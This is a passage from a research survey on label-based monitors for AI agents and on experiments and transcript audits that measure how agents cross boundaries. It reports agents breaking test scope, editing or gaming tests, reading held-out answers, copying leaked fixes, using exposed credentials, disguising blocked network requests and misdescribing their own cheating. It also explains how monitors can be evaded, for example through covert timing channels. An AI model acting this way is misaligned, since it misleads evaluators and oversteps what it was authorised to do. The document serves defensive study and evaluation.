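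One remedy is to fix the labels of shared places in advance. If a folder is permanently public, the monitor refuses any write to it from an agent that has read the secret, so the file is missing regardless of what the secret was. Fenton proved that with fixed labels, a run-time check has to consider only the assignments that actually run. Fixed labels also avoid a leak that Denning found in labels that can change. If an agent's edit makes a shared file unreadable to A, A may learn something from losing access.

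### Why a model's output takes every label in its context

In an ordinary program, an analyst can often see which inputs affect which outputs. If a line adds two public numbers, the result is public, even if the program holds a secret elsewhere in memory. A language model's source code gives no comparable guide. The model computes each piece of its output from the whole text before it, and nobody has a reliable way to show that a particular passage had no effect. As Kolluri and colleagues explain, the default is therefore to label the output with the join of all the inputs:

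label(output) = label(input 1) ⊔ label(input 2) ⊔ … ⊔ label(input n).

The rule has to cover the choice of tool as well as the text the model writes. Whether an agent sends an email may depend on something it has read, and the one-bit example shows that this choice can reveal a secret without quoting it.

Fenton's abstract machine handled choices of this kind by labelling the program's current position. The label rose when the program entered a branch that depended on a secret, and returned to its earlier value when the program left it. An agent's context label rises in the same way, but there is no comparable point at which to lower it, because the secret stays in the context and can affect everything that follows. If the harness shortens the conversation to a summary, the summary keeps the label. The label can drop only when the agent starts again from a context that contains neither the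 secret nor anything derived from it.

The rule is often too cautious. If an agent reads a confidential design and then corrects the spelling in a public README, the correction counts as confidential, even if the agent would have made the same one without the design. Some systems, such as FIDES and CaMeL, reduce this problem by storing tool results in variables that the planning model can pass on without reading.

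Even for ordinary programs, a practical checker must reject some harmless ones, because no general procedure can decide exactly which programs leak. Denning and Denning proved this using a program that changes y only if some other computation eventually stops. Deciding whether information reaches y would require deciding whether that computation stops, which no procedure can do for all programs. One of their examples of a harmless program copies a secret only if x is both zero and not zero. This never happens, but their checker rejects the program because the forbidden copy appears in the code.

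### What the agent knows and wants

In step 5 of the trace, the monitor used only the label {B, C} and the recipient D, so it would have refused the email whether the agent had misread the request, B had mistyped an address or a web page had hijacked the agent. Noninterference does not depend on motive either, because its definition covers every possible sequence of commands, including any that an agent might try if it knew every path, every encoding and the monitor's rules.

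A defender can therefore tell the agent what the rules are. Kolluri and colleagues give their agent the policy for each tool and the label of its own context, so that it can plan a route the monitor will allow. An agent that knows the labels has no more access than before and wastes fewer attempts, whereas giving an agent the path of a hidden file would defeat the purpose of hiding it.

The check can also come before the agent's code runs. In *Language-Based Agent Control*, Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) require the agent to write programs in a typed language, where each value has a declared type and the compiler rejects programs that misuse it. In their main example, an agent builds a bibliography that may contain only entries from DBLP, a computer-science database. Its programs can add only entries of a type called Trusted, and the only way to get one is to fetch it from DBLP. The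 agent can sort and filter entries, but a program that writes an invented one to the file fails the check and never runs. Zhou and colleagues prove that a property holds for the whole system if the language enforces it for every program that passes the check and all of the agent's code has to pass. An agent can give its subagents a stricter policy but not a looser one.

None of this works if the monitor is a language model instructed to refuse forbidden requests. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) point out that a monitor that refuses 99% of forbidden requests still allows 1%, which an agent can exploit. The risk grows with each attempt, as it does when an agent searches for hidden files.

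### What the guarantee depends on

The guarantee depends first on correct initial labels. If somebody marks the staffing plan as public, the monitor will always release it. Under the principle of fail-safe defaults, unlabelled files should get a restrictive label. Coarse labels also cause errors. Kim and colleagues give every response from a website the same label, although a site such as GitHub has both trustworthy and untrustworthy authors. Anything the model memorised in training enters its output without a label.

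Some secrets emerge only when someone combines harmless facts. Denning mentions a database in which names and salaries each have their own label, while a name paired with a salary can have a different one, so somebody has to anticipate such combinations. Goguen and Meseguer say explicitly that their approach does not cover the problem of inferring unauthorised facts from authorised ones.

Mediation also has to be complete, meaning that the monitor covers every read that could raise a label and every sink through which data could leave. If an agent can open a file through an unmonitored route, the context keeps a label that is too permissive, and later checks can allow data to leave when they should block it. Kim and colleagues partly address this. If their monitor fails to record a file access, it applies the most restrictive label, since the command may have read anything.

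The monitor and the software beneath it must work correctly, and the agent must not be able to alter the labels. Lampson required the same of the operating system, which he called the supervisor, and warned that a trustworthy one is hard to write. Checking programs in advance does not remove this requirement, because, as Denning noted, a faulty language implementation or a hardware failure can make a certified program insecure.

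Lastly, the model of the system must include every channel. Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. Denning left covert channels out of the lattice model, and Goguen and Meseguer assumed that their description of the system includes everything it shows to users. Models most often omit timing. An agent whose email the monitor refuses may still reveal a secret by taking longer over a task when the secret is "yes". Even a slow channel can matter, since the answers to twenty questions with four options each take up only 40 bits. Refusals can also carry information. Denning described a program that conveys a secret number by deliberately causing that many violations, which its owner then counts in the log.

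Lampson suggested that customers who can accept some leakage should limit the capacity of covert channels rather than try to close them. That seems reasonable for agents under goal pressure, because a covert channel is most useful to someone who has arranged to read it, and an agent that comes across a file during ordinary work usually has no such partner. Unwatched file routes and wrong labels are more urgent for these agents because they can expose data by accident.

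The two checks in the trace also differ in how much they depend on the model. The reader check holds even if the model misbehaves. The integrity check establishes only that untrusted data did not influence an action, not that the user wanted it. Before opening the web page, the agent could have decided to delete the old budget, and the monitor would have allowed it. Kolluri and colleagues therefore assume that the user, the planning model and the tools are trustworthy, and that attacks come through the data.

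### Declassification

Strict noninterference rules out many useful programs. A login page that rejects a wrong password reveals something about the right one, because its response depends on the stored password. The person who asked for the budget comparison may also have a good reason to show it to D. Allowing these disclosures requires *declassification*, the deliberate, authorised loosening of a confidentiality label.

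Bell and LaPadula exempted trusted programs from the star property. Goguen and Meseguer thought it needlessly dangerous to leave such programs unrestricted, and wanted a precise policy for each one. For example, the policy for a program that grades an agent against held-out test answers could let it release the score but not the answers. Each score still reveals a little about the answers, so the policy should also limit how many submissions the agent can make.

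A further danger is that an attacker may trigger the release or choose what it contains. *Robust declassification*, a term introduced by Steve Zdancewic and Andrew Myers in 2001, means that untrusted parties cannot influence the decision in this way. Kim and colleagues implement it by allowing data to leave if either of two conditions holds:

the context is labelled T, or every recipient is a permitted reader.

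Under this rule, the monitor allows the email to D in step 5 because the agent has so far read only trusted material. After the agent reads the web page in step 7, the monitor would refuse the same email because the page might have caused the agent to send it.

The exception is sensible for prompt injection but wrong for goal pressure. It assumes that an agent with only trusted material in its context sends data because the user wants it to. If the PHP researchers had labelled everything in their container as trusted, the exception would have let the agent submit a copy of the fix. Kim and colleagues say that their system can also restrict harm that comes from the model itself, including cheating under goal pressure, if the defender removes the exception. They expect this may require more approvals for harmless tasks.

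Integrity labels can also be loosened, which is called *endorsement*. Kolluri and colleagues describe an email that contains ten tasks for the agent. If the user endorses the email, the agent can do all ten without asking again, whereas an agent that reads it as untrusted needs approval for each. They decided against offering declassification in the same way, because whether private data should be released depends heavily on the situation. Their agent asks about each action instead.

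The protection depends partly on whoever approves exceptions. Kim and colleagues cite Anthropic as saying that users approve roughly 93% of Claude Code's permission requests and pay less attention as the requests accumulate. Label tracking can reduce the number of requests and show which data would go to whom, but Kim and colleagues have not tested whether this information improves people's decisions.

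## Experiments that place forbidden resources within an agent's reach

Researchers measure how often agents access forbidden resources by placing one within an agent's reach and counting the runs in which the agent accesses it. Most of these experiments either tell the agent what is off limits or enforce a rule from outside, so they test stated boundaries and access control and give only indirect evidence about hiding. An agent that breaks an explicit prohibition to finish a task would probably also open an unmentioned file, but the experiments do not measure how long it would take to find one.

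The results seem to conflict. In some studies agents cross the boundary in most runs, and in others they almost never do.

### Tasks with no permitted solution

*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) contains 30 tasks in which an agent tests the security of a web application for a client. The scope of each test lists the systems and actions the client has authorised. The agent has to recover a secret string, called a flag, but in every task it can do so only by going outside the scope. Caldwell and colleagues call these tasks dead ends.

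In one task, the agent has an ordinary user's account on a helpdesk website, and the flag is in a ticket that this account cannot see. The agent may try to open the ticket, but the site denies access. The site's documentation lists an internal function for reassigning tickets, which the agent could use to take over the ticket and read it. The task's scope prohibits changing who owns a ticket. In some runs, the agent found the function in the documentation and stopped without using it.

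Eight models attempted every task three times under each of three sets of instructions: no scope, a short informal scope, and the same scope as a formal document. This produced 2,160 trajectories (full records of single runs), of which 1,440 had a scope. The runs without a scope measure capability, since the agent is allowed to do whatever it needs to get the flag.

Caldwell and colleagues detected violations in two ways. First, a script checked whether the agent had submitted the flag. Under a scope, a submitted flag proves a violation, because no permitted route leads to it. But the script misses agents that broke the scope without finding the flag, or found it and did not submit it. A second language model, Claude Sonnet 5, therefore searched the remaining trajectories for tool calls outside the scope. Such a call counted even if the website refused it. If m is the share of runs with a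 submitted flag, and q is the share of the other runs in which the judge found a violation, the estimated violation rate is

m + (1 − m)q.

For Claude Sonnet 4.6, m was 32.2% and q was 49.2%, which gives 65.6%.

| Model | Solved without a scope | Violations proved by a flag | Estimated violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.1% | 9.4% | 30.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.1% | 32.2% | 65.6% |
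| Qwen3.6 35B | 67.8% | 23.3% | 57.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.4% | 18.9% | 45.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.4% | 13.3% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 44.4% | 20.0% | 39.4% |
| Trinity Large Thinking | 12.2% | 4.4% | 13.3% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 12.2% | 4.4% | 24.4% |

Submitted flags proved 227 violations, and the judge found another 331. In 46 of those 331 runs, the flag appeared in a tool's output but the agent never submitted it. Caldwell and colleagues repeatedly saw agents obtain the flag, treat it as out of scope, and search for a permitted route until they ran out of turns. Such restraint does not keep held-out data isolated, because the answer is already in the agent's context.

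The judge overcounted violations. An expert who checked 100 runs without knowing the judge's verdicts found that it had missed no violations, but that 14 of the 50 runs it had flagged were within scope. Correcting for this changes the range of estimated violation rates from 13.3–65.6% to 4.4–61.9%, so the rates at the top of the range remain high.

The flags give a lower bound on violations in these 30 tasks. Caldwell and colleagues also describe their estimates as an upper bound for work in which a permitted solution exists, as it usually does. To see why, suppose that a share d of an agent's tasks are dead ends. The agent breaks the scope in a share r of the dead ends and a share s of the other tasks. Its overall violation rate is then

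dr + (1 − d)s.

The overall rate cannot exceed r as long as s is no greater than r. For example, if r is 66%, d is 10% and s is 2%, the overall rate is 8.4%. The values of d and s are illustrative, and *ScopeBench* measures neither. The bound assumes that agents break rules less often when they have another way to finish. That is plausible, but an agent may also take a forbidden shortcut because it is quicker. Agents might also behave differently with a real client, since searching for a flag resembles a hacking game.

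Capability did not determine how well a model kept to the scope. Claude Opus 4.8 solved more tasks than Claude Sonnet 4.6 without a scope, but broke the scope less than half as often when it had one. Adherence means stopping when only forbidden routes to the flag remain, and a weak agent can look well behaved because it never gets that far. Among the other seven models, however, violations rose fairly steadily with capability, so the evidence that a very capable model can also keep to its scope comes mainly from Opus 4.8.

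Formal wording did not help overall. Across all eight models, violation rates under the formal and informal scopes differed by only 0.4 percentage points. Opus 4.8 violated the informal scope 11.1 points more often, but 30 tasks are too few to establish an effect for a single model.

### Locked and unlocked workspaces

An earlier study, *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025), altered the tests in existing coding benchmarks so that they contradicted the written task. The researchers told agents to follow the written task and leave the tests alone, so an agent could pass only by disobeying. On tasks from real code bases, GPT-5 passed 76% of the time when the researchers changed one expected result, and 54% of the time when they added a test that contradicted an existing one.

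They also varied the agents' access to the tests. By default, agents could read and change them. When the researchers hid the tests, cheating fell to almost zero, but the agents also did worse on the original, solvable tasks. "Hidden" here means that the researchers removed the tests entirely rather than leaving them where agents might find them.

Read-only tests were a compromise. Agents did about as well on the solvable tasks as with full access, and could no longer pass by editing a test. This helped most with Claude Opus 4.1, which had cheated mainly that way. But agents could still read the tests, so they could write code that recognised a particular test and returned the expected result.

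*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) compared four sets of access rules for agents that improve machine-learning models. The agent edits a training program, and a scoring program then measures how well the trained model does on held-out data. An agent can raise the score dishonestly by changing the scoring program or by training on the held-out data. The first tests used scripted attacks that tried both methods.

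| Access rules | Changing the score | Reading held-out data during training |
|---|---|---|
| Open workspace | Always succeeded | Always succeeded |
| Score computed from an outside copy of the program | Never succeeded | Always succeeded |
| Held-out data blocked during training | Always succeeded | Never succeeded |
| Both protections | Never succeeded | Never succeeded |

Each protection closed one route and left the other fully open. The attacks were scripted, so these results show which routes the rules closed but not how often an agent would try them.

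Atinafu and Cohen then ran unscripted agents, told only to improve the score. These agents tried to change the scoring program in half of their runs but made no logged attempt to read the held-out data. This result does not establish that agents leave such data alone. The models, TinyLlama and Qwen1.5-7B, were small and old even when the study appeared. They proposed edits for another program to apply instead of exploring with a shell, so they had fewer chances to come across the data. The logging could also miss reads by other programs that the training code started.

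The figure of one half is also hard to interpret. The study used two agent designs equally often, so the result would be the same if one design always changed the scoring program and the other never did.

Both protections together lengthened the median run by about 2% when the agent made no edits. For the unscripted agents, computing the score outside the workspace added roughly 25–31%, partly because of the extra checks.

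### A rules file and a gate

Many programming teams write rules for coding agents in a file at the top of a code base, and the harness adds that file to the agent's context. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, set out to compare such a file with an enforced check, or gate, placed between the agent and a mock web service. The gate used a fixed list, not a language model, to identify forbidden requests, which it refused and logged.

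Three agents took part in this comparison: Claude Code, Codex CLI, and OpenCode running a DeepSeek model. Each worked with no rules file, with the rules file, and with a neutral file of about the same length. Dhuri turned off the products' own permission prompts and gave the agents small code bases with four kinds of boundary:

- The approved web address refused the agent's request, while an older address marked "do not use" would have completed the job.
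- The agent's credential did not work. A more powerful one was in a file the task did not need, and the documentation described a destructive administrator command.
- A planted instruction told the agent to send its credential to another address.
- A planted recommendation told the agent to install an invented software package.

With the gate in place, agents tried to access forbidden resources in 5 of 90 steps. They sent 11 forbidden requests, all from OpenCode, and the gate blocked every one. Without a gate, agents given the neutral file accessed forbidden resources in 4 of 60 runs.

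Most of these cases involved planted content, so they are better evidence about prompt injection than about goal pressure. At the first two boundaries alone, agents tried to cross in 2 of 60 gated steps and succeeded in 1 of 30 ungated runs. In three more of those ungated runs, OpenCode sent a request to the destructive command, but the mock service itself rejected it.

We cannot tell from the study whether the rules file worked. Dhuri had planned to test agents with the rules file and with no file, in each case with and without the gate. An error in the script that started the runs put all these agents behind the gate at the three boundaries that involved web requests. None crossed, but the gate would have stopped them anyway. The number of attempts is more informative, but agents made only three with no file and two with the rules file. The package boundary had no gate, and no agent crossed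 it in 15 runs with no file or in 15 with the rules file. With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval for the difference extends about 20 percentage points in either direction. Dhuri had decided in advance to give no verdict on fewer than 20 runs per condition.

The gate did what it was supposed to do, but only for requests that Dhuri could list in advance.

In a separate part of the study, four agents given ordinary programming tasks interpreted the same rules differently. Codex CLI applied a rule about repeatable requests, such as payments, to parts of the code the task had not named. It passed 99.0% of the held-out tests without the rules file but only 67.7% with it. No other agent's score changed by as much as 2.5 percentage points. The effect of a written boundary therefore depends on how the agent interprets it, even when the agent is trying to comply, whereas the gate applied the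 same list to every agent.

### Why the rates differ

The largest factor is probably whether the agent has a permitted way to succeed. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models tasks that they could solve honestly or through a shortcut, such as reading the grader's files or skipping a required step. Shortcut rates ranged from 0% to 13.9%, well below the highest rates in *ScopeBench* and *ImpossibleBench*. Models that almost never took shortcuts on the standard tasks took them more often on harder versions, which suggests that an honest solution restrains an agent less when it is hard to reach.

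These studies used different models, so some of the gap could come from the models themselves. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) provides a better comparison because it ran the same four recent models on two existing benchmarks. The models cheated on 78–100% of the tasks in *ImpossibleBench*, but on at most 2% in EvilGenie, another test of cheating by coding agents. A model's measured rate of cheating can therefore depend heavily on the test.

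But the first two boundaries in Dhuri's study also left agents no permitted way to finish, and agents rarely crossed them. At the refused web address, they stopped and reported the problem in 44 of 45 runs. *ScopeBench*, by contrast, asked for a file containing only the flag, which left less room for an honest report of failure. It also cast the agent as a security tester, whose job normally includes looking for ways around barriers.

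Zhong and colleagues told agents they could end a run by flagging a faulty task for a human. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9%, and that of OpenAI's o3 fell from 49% to 12%, but Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, gave eight models repair tasks with obstacles that only outside help could remove, such as a source folder the agent had no right to change. By about the eighth step, the agents had usually seen enough to tell that they needed help, but they made an average of 39 more tool calls. In 3.89% of runs, they then did something unsafe, such as guessing a password, trying to read protected credentials or disabling a test. Adding a tool for requesting human help, with instructions for using it, reduced the rate to 0.68%. The agents could already end a run by reporting that they had not verified their work, which may be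 why the rate was fairly low even without the help tool.

Results also vary by model. In the same study, Gemini 3.5 Flash made unsafe requests in 18.0% of runs without the help tool, compared with 4.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Thaman compared two DeepSeek models that shared a base but differed in their later training. The one trained mainly by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, took shortcuts in 13.9% of runs, compared with 0.6% for the other. Other parts of their training also differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

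Instructions can also change how often agents cheat. On one set of tasks in *ImpossibleBench*, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% to 1% when the prompt told it to stop and explain any faulty test. On more complex tasks from real code bases, a similar change reduced the rate only from 66% to 54%. A case study in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) describes agents that broke a firm constraint when the request was urgent, but refused when they faced the same deadlock without urgency.

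The experiments disagree partly because they count different things. *ScopeBench* counts any tool call outside the scope, even if the target refuses it, while *ImpossibleBench* counts only runs that pass the altered tests. Chen and colleagues count a short list of serious actions and ignore many smaller ones. In *ScopeBench*, the rate for Opus 4.8 is 9.4% when counting flags and 30.0% when counting every forbidden call.

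The range matters more to a defender than the average, because nobody can be sure that an agent will never meet a dead end. Low rates also add up over many runs, as they do over a longer search. If an agent crosses in 2% of runs, the chance of at least one crossing in 100 independent runs is about 87%.

### Files the agent was not told about

A few of these results do concern hiding, because nobody had told the agents that the data existed. In one of Thaman's tasks, the agent had to search a large log for records that matched certain conditions, which takes about eight tool calls. The grader's folder contained the correct answers, and the task did not mention the folder or forbid the agent to read it. An agent using o3 listed the task directory, found the answers and copied them in two tool calls. When Thaman removed the folder, the same agent solved the task honestly.

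Dhuri's more powerful credential was similarly exposed, in a file the agent had no need to open. Without a rules file, OpenCode found and used it in all five runs. The rules file told agents never to use a credential they had not received for the task. With it, the credential never reached the mock service in five runs, although OpenCode tried to use a credential in a request that the gate blocked. Claude Code mentioned finding the credential in two runs and did not use it. Five runs per condition are too few to establish that the rule made the difference, but they show that putting a credential in an unrelated file did not keep it from these agents.

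Dhuri's harness accidentally left access keys for four companies' services in every agent's environment settings. During one run, OpenCode listed those settings and printed all four keys. No agent used another company's key, but the keys entered the context and went to the model's provider with the rest of the tool output.

Not mentioning a file also gives up whatever protection a prohibition would provide. *Overeager Coding Agents* measures how often agents go beyond what the user authorised during harmless tasks, for instance by deleting a credentials backup while clearing out temporary files. According to a 2026 survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, removing the statement of what the agent was authorised to do raised this rate from 0.0% to 17.1% for Claude Code. Someone who hides a file therefore has to weigh the protection a prohibition offers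 against the risk that it reveals the file's location.

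## Audits of agents that found answers left in their environment

Many coding benchmarks have accidentally tested whether agents find answers that the task doesn't mention. Their designers chose bugs that programmers had already fixed, gave the agent the code from before the fix, and asked for a repair. The original fix was still on the public web, and often in the git history on the agent's disk. Researchers can read the transcripts to see how often agents found it.

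Transcript audits study answers that people left in the environment by accident, so they reflect everyday carelessness better than experiments with planted files do. However, an auditor has to infer from the transcript where an agent's answer came from, whereas an experimenter can record when the agent opens a planted file.

### How an audit works

Auditors usually have language models read transcripts first because people don't have time to read thousands of long ones. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates AI models, explains its procedure in *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025). Three models each receive the transcript, the score, the intended solution, and a list of known ways to cheat, with examples. Each model names the types of cheating it finds, gives reasons, cites the relevant messages, and rates its confidence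 from 1 to 10. CAISI reported cases with an average confidence of at least 5, and people checked every case in which cheating had succeeded.

According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, giving the reviewing models the intended solution made them much more reliable. Without it, they often mistook legitimate solutions for cheating, especially in hacking tasks, which hide their answers in many different ways.

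Auditors also have to decide what counts as cheating. Hamin and Edelman, who introduced CAISI's audit, count any solution that exploits a flaw in the test and makes its result invalid, even if the agent broke no stated rule. Luo, Luu and colleagues use a stricter standard in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026). They generally require a concrete bypass, evidence that the agent chose it knowingly, and a connection to the grade. This standard is better for judging a model's conduct, but CAISI's is better for judging whether hiding the answer worked, because hiding has failed once the agent has the answer, whatever the agent understood about the rules.

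### Cursor's audit of SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench Pro has 731 public tasks in which an agent changes a real code base and hidden tests check the result. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain, 2026) reported Cursor's audit of 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest reasoning effort, Max. Reward hacking means getting a high score through a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. The auditing model read each task and the full transcript of the run, but was not told whether the run had passed.

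In 57% of the 731 runs, the agent found the accepted fix or the corrected file on the public web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, it searched the git history supplied with the task, found the later commit that fixed the bug, and copied the patch. Cursor was using old copies of the task environments. The maintainers of SWE-bench, the original benchmark in this family, have since removed later commits from their environments.

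Jain also reported that Opus had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful runs. This differs from the sum of 57% and 9% because those percentages include failed runs, and adding them would count a run twice if the agent used both routes. If the audited runs are the ones behind the model's 87.1% score, about 637 runs passed, and about 401 of those used a retrieved fix. The other 236 or so successes make up only 32% of all tasks.

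Some clues to the fix were easy for defenders to overlook, including an ordinary installed program. One task in a related benchmark, SWE-bench Multilingual, concerned an old bug in jq, a data-processing program. The agent tried to reproduce the bug, but the copy of jq on its system was newer than the fix and worked correctly. The agent inferred that somebody had already solved the problem and started looking for the solution.

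### What the score drop measures

Cursor then removed the old git history, blocked network access except to approved package registries (which supply the libraries a program needs), and reran the tests. On SWE-bench Pro, Opus 4.8 Max's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The score of Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, and Opus 4.6's fell by less than one percentage point.

The drop for Opus 4.8 Max is much smaller than the share of its successes that used a retrieved fix, because an agent may copy a fix for a bug it could have repaired itself. Let r be the share of all tasks that an agent passes with a retrieved fix, and h the share of those that it could also pass without one. If nothing else changes, closing every route to the fixes lowers the score by

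r(1 − h).

For Opus 4.8 Max, r is about 55% and the drop is 14.1 percentage points, so h is about 74%. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar figure from a direct count. A frontier model passed 351 tasks after copying solutions from the code-hosting site GitHub, and it still passed 237 of them (68%) when GitHub was blocked.

So the size of the drop does not show how often a model retrieved fixes. Opus 4.6's drop may be small because it retrieved few fixes, or because it retrieved many that it did not need. Composer 2.5 may have retrieved fixes only as often as Opus 4.8 Max and still dropped 20.7 points, if it could solve 62% of those tasks alone instead of 74%. Jain therefore treats the gap as a proxy for the combined effect of closing these routes.

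Other effects can distort the gap in either direction. Blocking the web also removes documentation that an honest agent might use, and some results change by chance from run to run. But Cursor's restricted setup may have left some routes open. It allowed package registries, and CAISI had found an agent installing a newer version of a library to read the corrected code. The restrictions also don't remove fixes that a model memorised in training.

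The gap also depends on which routes a researcher closes and how the prompt is worded. Gupta and colleagues examined only leaked git history and found that it had inflated scores on SWE-bench Pro by up to 6.9% for the affected models. Jain notes, without giving figures, that agents tried to cheat more when the prompt told them to keep working without stopping.

### GPT models and reasoning effort

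Jain reports generally smaller gaps for GPT models but does not explain why. The detailed figures are for SWE-bench Multilingual, where the difference between the model families depends heavily on reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 4.0 points | 1.6 | 1.1 | – |
| High | 3.8 | 3.7 | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| Extra high | 8.2 | 5.1 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
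| Maximum | 9.1 | 4.3 | – | – |

At high effort, all four models lost between 2.6 and 3.8 points. Opus 4.8 lost far more than the others only at the two highest settings, although different companies' settings may not represent the same amount of work. A smaller gap could mean that the GPT models retrieved fewer fixes or that they could solve more of the same tasks unaided. The second explanation seems less likely because they also scored lower than Opus 4.8 in the restricted setup at extra high effort.

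Later GPT models did not follow this pattern. Luo and colleagues audited successful runs on the first version of SWE-bench Pro, comparing models on tasks that all of them had passed. Among OpenAI's models, the share of tasks with violations rose from 2% for GPT-5.1 to 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol, then fell to zero for GPT-6 Astra. Among Anthropic's models, it rose from 24% for Opus 4.7 to 73% for Claude Fable 5, then fell to 11% for Fable 5.1.

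Those percentages count a task if any passing attempt at it was a violation. The models also had different harnesses and network access. A model that stops copying may fail a task, which removes that task from the comparison. This cannot explain most of the fall between the two Fable models, because the rates were still 67% and 11% on the 36 tasks that both passed. A defender therefore cannot assume that the next model will retrieve answers as often as the last one, even if both come from the same company.

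### Cursor's commercial interest

Cursor competes with the companies whose models it tested, so it could gain if customers came to distrust its competitors' public scores. According to the DeepLearning.AI article *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Cursor's Composer 2.5 rivals Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 at a fraction of the price. Jain also recommends benchmarks built from private code, such as Cursor's CursorBench, which would be harder for outsiders to check.

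But the study also reported that Composer 2.5 had the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro, and Jain says Cursor does not consider the model's standard score there reliable. Researchers at Scale AI, which publishes the benchmark and had little reason to discredit it, found the same kind of copying. There is therefore good evidence that the problem exists. The figures of 57% and 63% are less certain, because Jain gives no error rate for the auditing model.

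### Earlier audits

CAISI's 2025 audit found much lower rates. On SWE-bench Verified, an older benchmark of the same kind, agents succeeded by looking up newer code in 0.1% of all runs. On Cybench, a set of tasks from hacking competitions, they succeeded by finding answers or walkthroughs online in 0.3% of all runs. Hamin and Edelman present both figures as lower bounds.

These agents had internet access, so sealed environments do not explain the low rates. CAISI had tested older models, such as o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, and only o3 and GPT-5 succeeded in these ways. Opus 4 opened some later commits in the git history, but not the one with the official fix. Agents tried to solve tasks in unintended ways much more often than they succeeded. CAISI also discovered that agents had found a Cybench answer that somebody had left in a configuration file by mistake.

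*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the evaluation organisation METR, describes a test in which o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. The scorer computed the correct result first, then compared the program's output with it. o3's program traced back through the function calls that had started it, found the scorer's result in memory and returned that instead of doing the calculation. Keeping the answer out of every file would not have prevented this, because the scorer and the agent's program shared the same memory.

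### Answers that came with the task

Sometimes an agent has an answer because a developer supplied it. In *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, Stein, Brown and colleagues present Meerkat, an auditing system that groups similar transcripts, then has an agent search the groups for evidence, including evidence spread over several runs. They applied it to 364 transcripts from the top-ranked entry on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The entrant's harness gave the agent an instruction file, which contained the exact answers the grader expected for two tasks.

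In one of those runs, the agent read the answer in the file, submitted it, and then checked it against the same file. Stein and colleagues replaced the results of every run that mentioned the file with results from the next-best entry using the same model. The entry's score fell from 81.8% to 71.7%, and its rank fell from first to fourteenth. This calculation may overstate the effect of the leaked answers, since the agent may have received only harmless advice in some of the replaced runs.

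Stein and colleagues call this developer cheating. The transcripts are clear evidence that the file held the answers, but weaker evidence of how the answers got there. In the published example, the file contains a note that an earlier run had failed, along with the answer that run should have submitted, so an automatic note-taking system might have written it. Either way, the agent was supposed to read the file, so limiting its searches would not have helped, but checking what the harness loads before each run would have.

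Meerkat also found agents that cheated on their own initiative. On Cybench, it identified 16 such runs, or 3.4% of the 464 successful ones. CAISI's 0.3% is a share of all runs, so the two percentages are not comparable. Stein and colleagues estimate that the real difference from earlier audits is about fourfold.

Some tasks require the file that contains the answer. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* describes one from CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. The task was to run three programs and report the labels of two lines in the resulting plot. The agent read the labels in the plotting code and never ran the programs. The designers could not have removed that code, since the agent needed it to make the plot. To prevent this shortcut, they would have had to ask for something that only running the programs could reveal.

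### What audits miss

The same study compared AI scanners with human reviewers. A scanner using GPT-5.4 detected 70% of the cases in which people judged that the agent had improper access to an answer, and wrongly flagged 16% of the other runs. One using Claude Sonnet 4.6 detected 42% and wrongly flagged 5%. If π is the true share of such cases, s the share of them that the scanner detects, and f the share of other runs that it flags, then the proportion of flags that are correct is

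πs / (πs + (1 − π)f).

If agents retrieved answers in 1% of runs, only about 4% of the GPT-5.4 scanner's flags would be correct, compared with about 87% if they did so in 60% of runs. Human checks are therefore essential where retrieval is rare. But checking only the flagged runs doesn't find the cases the scanner missed, so CAISI's rates are lower bounds.

METR compared two ways of finding cheating in the same set of runs. A check for suspiciously high scores found three cases, and a monitoring model found four, including two of the same ones. Of the five known cases, the score check missed two and the monitoring model missed one. Both may have missed others.

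Human reviewers also disagree about whether a run was legitimate. Two members of Luo's team independently labelled 39 runs and agreed on 34 (87%), but they would have agreed on about 83% by chance because nearly all the runs fell into one category.

An agent's transcript does not always show where an answer came from. In one security task, an agent used a secret key it had not read during the run, apparently because the model had memorised it. Neither the scanners nor the human reviewer could determine whether this was a clear violation. A program the agent writes may also read a file without printing its contents, and operating-system logs can record that access even if the transcript does not.

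Asking an agent about its conduct does not reliably fill the gaps in an audit. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute examined models' attempts to cheat on its hacking tasks. When asked afterwards, models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and some described it as allowed. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating.

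### Repairing environments and training models

AISI suggests that training models not to cheat would be a more fundamental remedy than catching them, although it expects such training to be difficult. One argument for training is that repairs to an environment often leave another shortcut open. In three repairs that Luo and colleagues studied, blocking the recorded route still left agents another way to reach the same information. Dan and colleagues found that when agents could not download a software library, some forged one, which would have earned them a pass if the grader had run in the same container. In another run, Gemini 3.8 Flash disguised a request to a package service as traffic to the model, but the network controls blocked it.

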